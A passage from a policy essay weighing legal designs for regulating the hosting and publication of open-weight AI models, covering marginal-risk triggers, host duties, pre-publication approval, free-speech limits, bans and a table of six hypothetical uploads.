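The answers to these objections suggest that marginal risk might work better for deciding which tier of rules applies to a model than for deciding whether hosting is regulated at all. Every commercial upload would still trigger regulation. This would be a modest change, since the AI Act already has a stricter tier for the most advanced models. To limit risk creep, a regulator could reserve the lighter tier for models that add little risk beyond today's best open model and also stay below a risk ceiling measured from a fixed year. Mistakes would be easier to correct than under a marginal-risk trigger, because the Commission would already know who the provider was and could demand more tests.

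A legislature could also put duties on hosts, but only for models that a regulator has listed. A host might have to remove a listed model or check who downloads it.

The most restrictive design would require developers of powerful models to submit them to a regulator and get its approval before publishing the weights. The regulator would consider marginal risk along with other evidence.

### Chokepoints for a downloadable file

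American export controls give some idea of how duties on hosts might work. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt.

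The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes this as evidence that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. This marginal-risk argument against a control would apply equally to a downloadable model with close competitors.

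Anthropic could obey the order because it ran both models itself, but a repository cannot disable other people's copies of a model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the 2025 licensing rule did not cover open weights because nobody can practically contain them after publication.

MacCarthy would use both repositories such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out servers as chokepoints for dangerous open models. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise see repositories as the natural place for identity checks once a developer no longer controls access. Cloud companies are probably the better chokepoint for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, because most people would have to rent servers to run it, wherever they got the files. If a model can run on a laptop, the repository may be the only chokepoint, and it stops working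 as soon as copies spread.

An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, which would destroy the openness of the release while doing little about domestic misuse. A list limits that loss of openness to the listed models. A host could also check everyone, wherever they lived, so a hosting duty could cover domestic misuse too.

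The Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring would probably not prevent a duty in the EU to look for particular listed files, because that search is much narrower than general monitoring. A court might still have to decide how hard the host must look for altered copies.

### Approval and free speech

Requiring approval before publication would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts are very reluctant to let officials block speech in advance. In the 1990s, the State Department refused under its export rules to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He sued, and a district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech, as an article in Lawfare recounts.

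People write source code and can read it, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard restrictions on open releases as a prior restraint, meaning a block on speech before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems prudent, since a court might otherwise strike down the whole system after the government had come to rely on it.

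Such protections could put the burden of proof on the agency. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove their case if they wanted to stop a film. If similar rules applied to weights, an agency would have little time to test a model and would have to show that its release was too dangerous. Evidence like that of the earlier trial, which measured a margin of 4 points, would not be enough, so many releases near the threshold would go ahead.

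The First Amendment does not bind the EU, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression but allows proportionate limits. The legality of a European approval system would therefore depend more on whether its tests and delays were proportionate.

There is also a practical problem. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), the software developer Dries Buytaert abandons his earlier idea of regulating software as the United States regulates drugs, and argues for rules at each point where somebody has control. Drug regulators approve a medicine for particular uses, but an open-weight model has no such list of uses, and the harm may come from a version that a stranger made after the approval.

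### Whether a ban could work

An approval system also needs a way to deal with models that fail. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) consider what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it relies on.

MacCarthy opposes banning open models in general but wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child abuse imagery despite the same objection. He expects a ban enforced through repositories and cloud companies to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. He accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore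 facilities and suggests cooperation with China.

His reply is convincing for ordinary companies and casual users, but less so for a determined attacker, who needs only one copy. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, because nobody can copy a gun for free. A ban would work best against very large models, which are hard to run without renting servers that can be traced.

A ban would also deprive defenders of useful models. Uren opposes an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because of their value in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia published, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but still rejects prohibition. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, so it has a financial interest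 in the outcome.

For Europe, a ban on foreign open models could mean more dependence on American APIs, which can become unavailable quickly, as Anthropic's users found in June. Allowing the downloads does not guarantee independence either. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China's free models are part of a commercial strategy of giving away the weights, selling products around them and controlling the resulting dependency.

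The developers' own governments may restrict the release of models before a hosting threshold applies. In July, Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. China could stop a Chinese developer before it uploaded a model, which the EU could not easily do.

### Six uploads under the four designs

In these cases, the original developer is assumed to be a company, the baseline is the best open-weight model, and the threshold is 5 percentage points. No court or regulator has decided these cases under these designs, so the entries are inferences.

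| Upload | Marginal risk is the trigger | Upload is the trigger, marginal risk sets the tier | Hosts have duties for listed models | Approval before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model stronger than any open one | Law applies only if the margin is above 5 points | Law applies, probably in the strict tier | Host must act once the regulator lists the model | Developer must wait for a decision |
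| A model weaker than the best open one | Law probably does not apply | Law applies in the lighter tier | Probably not on the list | Developer may still have to apply |
| An identical copy that a hobbyist re-uploads | Law usually does not apply | Hobbyist has no duties, developer keeps its own | Host must act if the original is on the list | Depends on the decision about the original |
| A derivative without safeguards, made with little compute | Depends on the baseline | Modifier usually has no duties | Host must act if the listing extends to derivatives | Modifier needs approval but is unlikely to ask |
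| The strongest model, first uploaded a year later | Law probably does not apply | Law applies, perhaps in the lighter tier | Probably not on the list | Developer must apply, with better prospects |
| A model whose developer excludes EU use but leaves it downloadable there | Margin does not settle whether EU law applies | Depends on whether the exclusion is clear enough | Host can block downloads in the EU | Developer may claim it needs no approval |

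Weaker models cause little disagreement. Even an approval system could use a compute or benchmark screen to let most of them through without a full review.

A marginal-risk trigger can miss a model stronger than any open one, even though such a model should be the easiest to regulate. In the invented example, the model with a 34 percent success rate would be the most dangerous model available to download, but the law would not cover it because its 4-point margin would be too small. If uploading a model triggered regulation, the developer would at least have to identify itself and document the model. A host list would work only if the regulator acted before copies spread, so the regulator would need advance notice from the developer, as the Commission already gets for the largest models.

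The hobbyist's identical copy adds almost no risk while the original is still available. But if a regulator has had the official page removed, the copy restores casual users' access. Rules for providers would not help, because the hobbyist did not develop the model and may not be acting commercially. A host can easily recognise an exact copy by computing the file's digital fingerprint and checking it against the list. This would not work for a derivative, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

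### The derivative and the baseline

Hosting a derivative without safeguards can add marginal risk because not every attacker can remove the safeguards themselves. A baseline that assumes they all can would wrongly put that risk at zero. Suppose 40 percent of attackers can remove them and succeed 34 percent of the time, while the rest run into refusals and succeed 12 percent of the time. The average success rate is 20.8 percent. If somebody uploads a ready-made version that every attacker finds, the average rises to 34 percent, an increase of 13.2 points, even though the derivative adds no new capability.

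A marginal-risk trigger could therefore apply to this upload, which rules based on compute would miss. But the person responsible would often be a hobbyist who had no idea what share of attackers could remove the safeguards and who would be poorly placed to write a risk assessment. The original developer is better placed to consider such versions before publishing the model. After publication, a host could help by looking for derivatives of listed models whose uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards. Uploaders who hide a model's origin would be much harder to catch.

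### The same file a year later

If the developer of the strongest model waits a year to release its weights, they will be just as useful to an attacker, but better open models will probably exist by then. Treating the later upload more lightly can be reasonable, because defenders will have had time to fix software flaws and attackers will gain less from one more model. A developer that delays for this reason makes the release safer.

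Under a marginal-risk trigger, the developer could avoid every duty by waiting until better models were public, even if those models came from companies that ignored the law. The upload trigger would lighten the developer's safety duties and keep its other duties. Under an approval system, the regulator could also consider how much total risk had risen during the year, although refusing this model would do little to reduce the risk from models already public.

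### A licence that excludes Europe

A clause that forbids use in the EU does not stop anyone there from downloading the model. It may keep law-abiding companies away, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, so the model's marginal risk stays about the same. A court could not use that risk to determine whether the developer had placed the model on the EU market.

Making the upload the trigger does not fully solve the problem either, because it leaves open whether a licence clause excluding the EU is enough. A legislature could recognise an exclusion only if the developer also blocks downloads from the EU. With a host list, the licence would not matter, because Hugging Face serves users in the EU and could block a listed model there whatever its developer intended. Users could still get around the block with a VPN, which hides their location.
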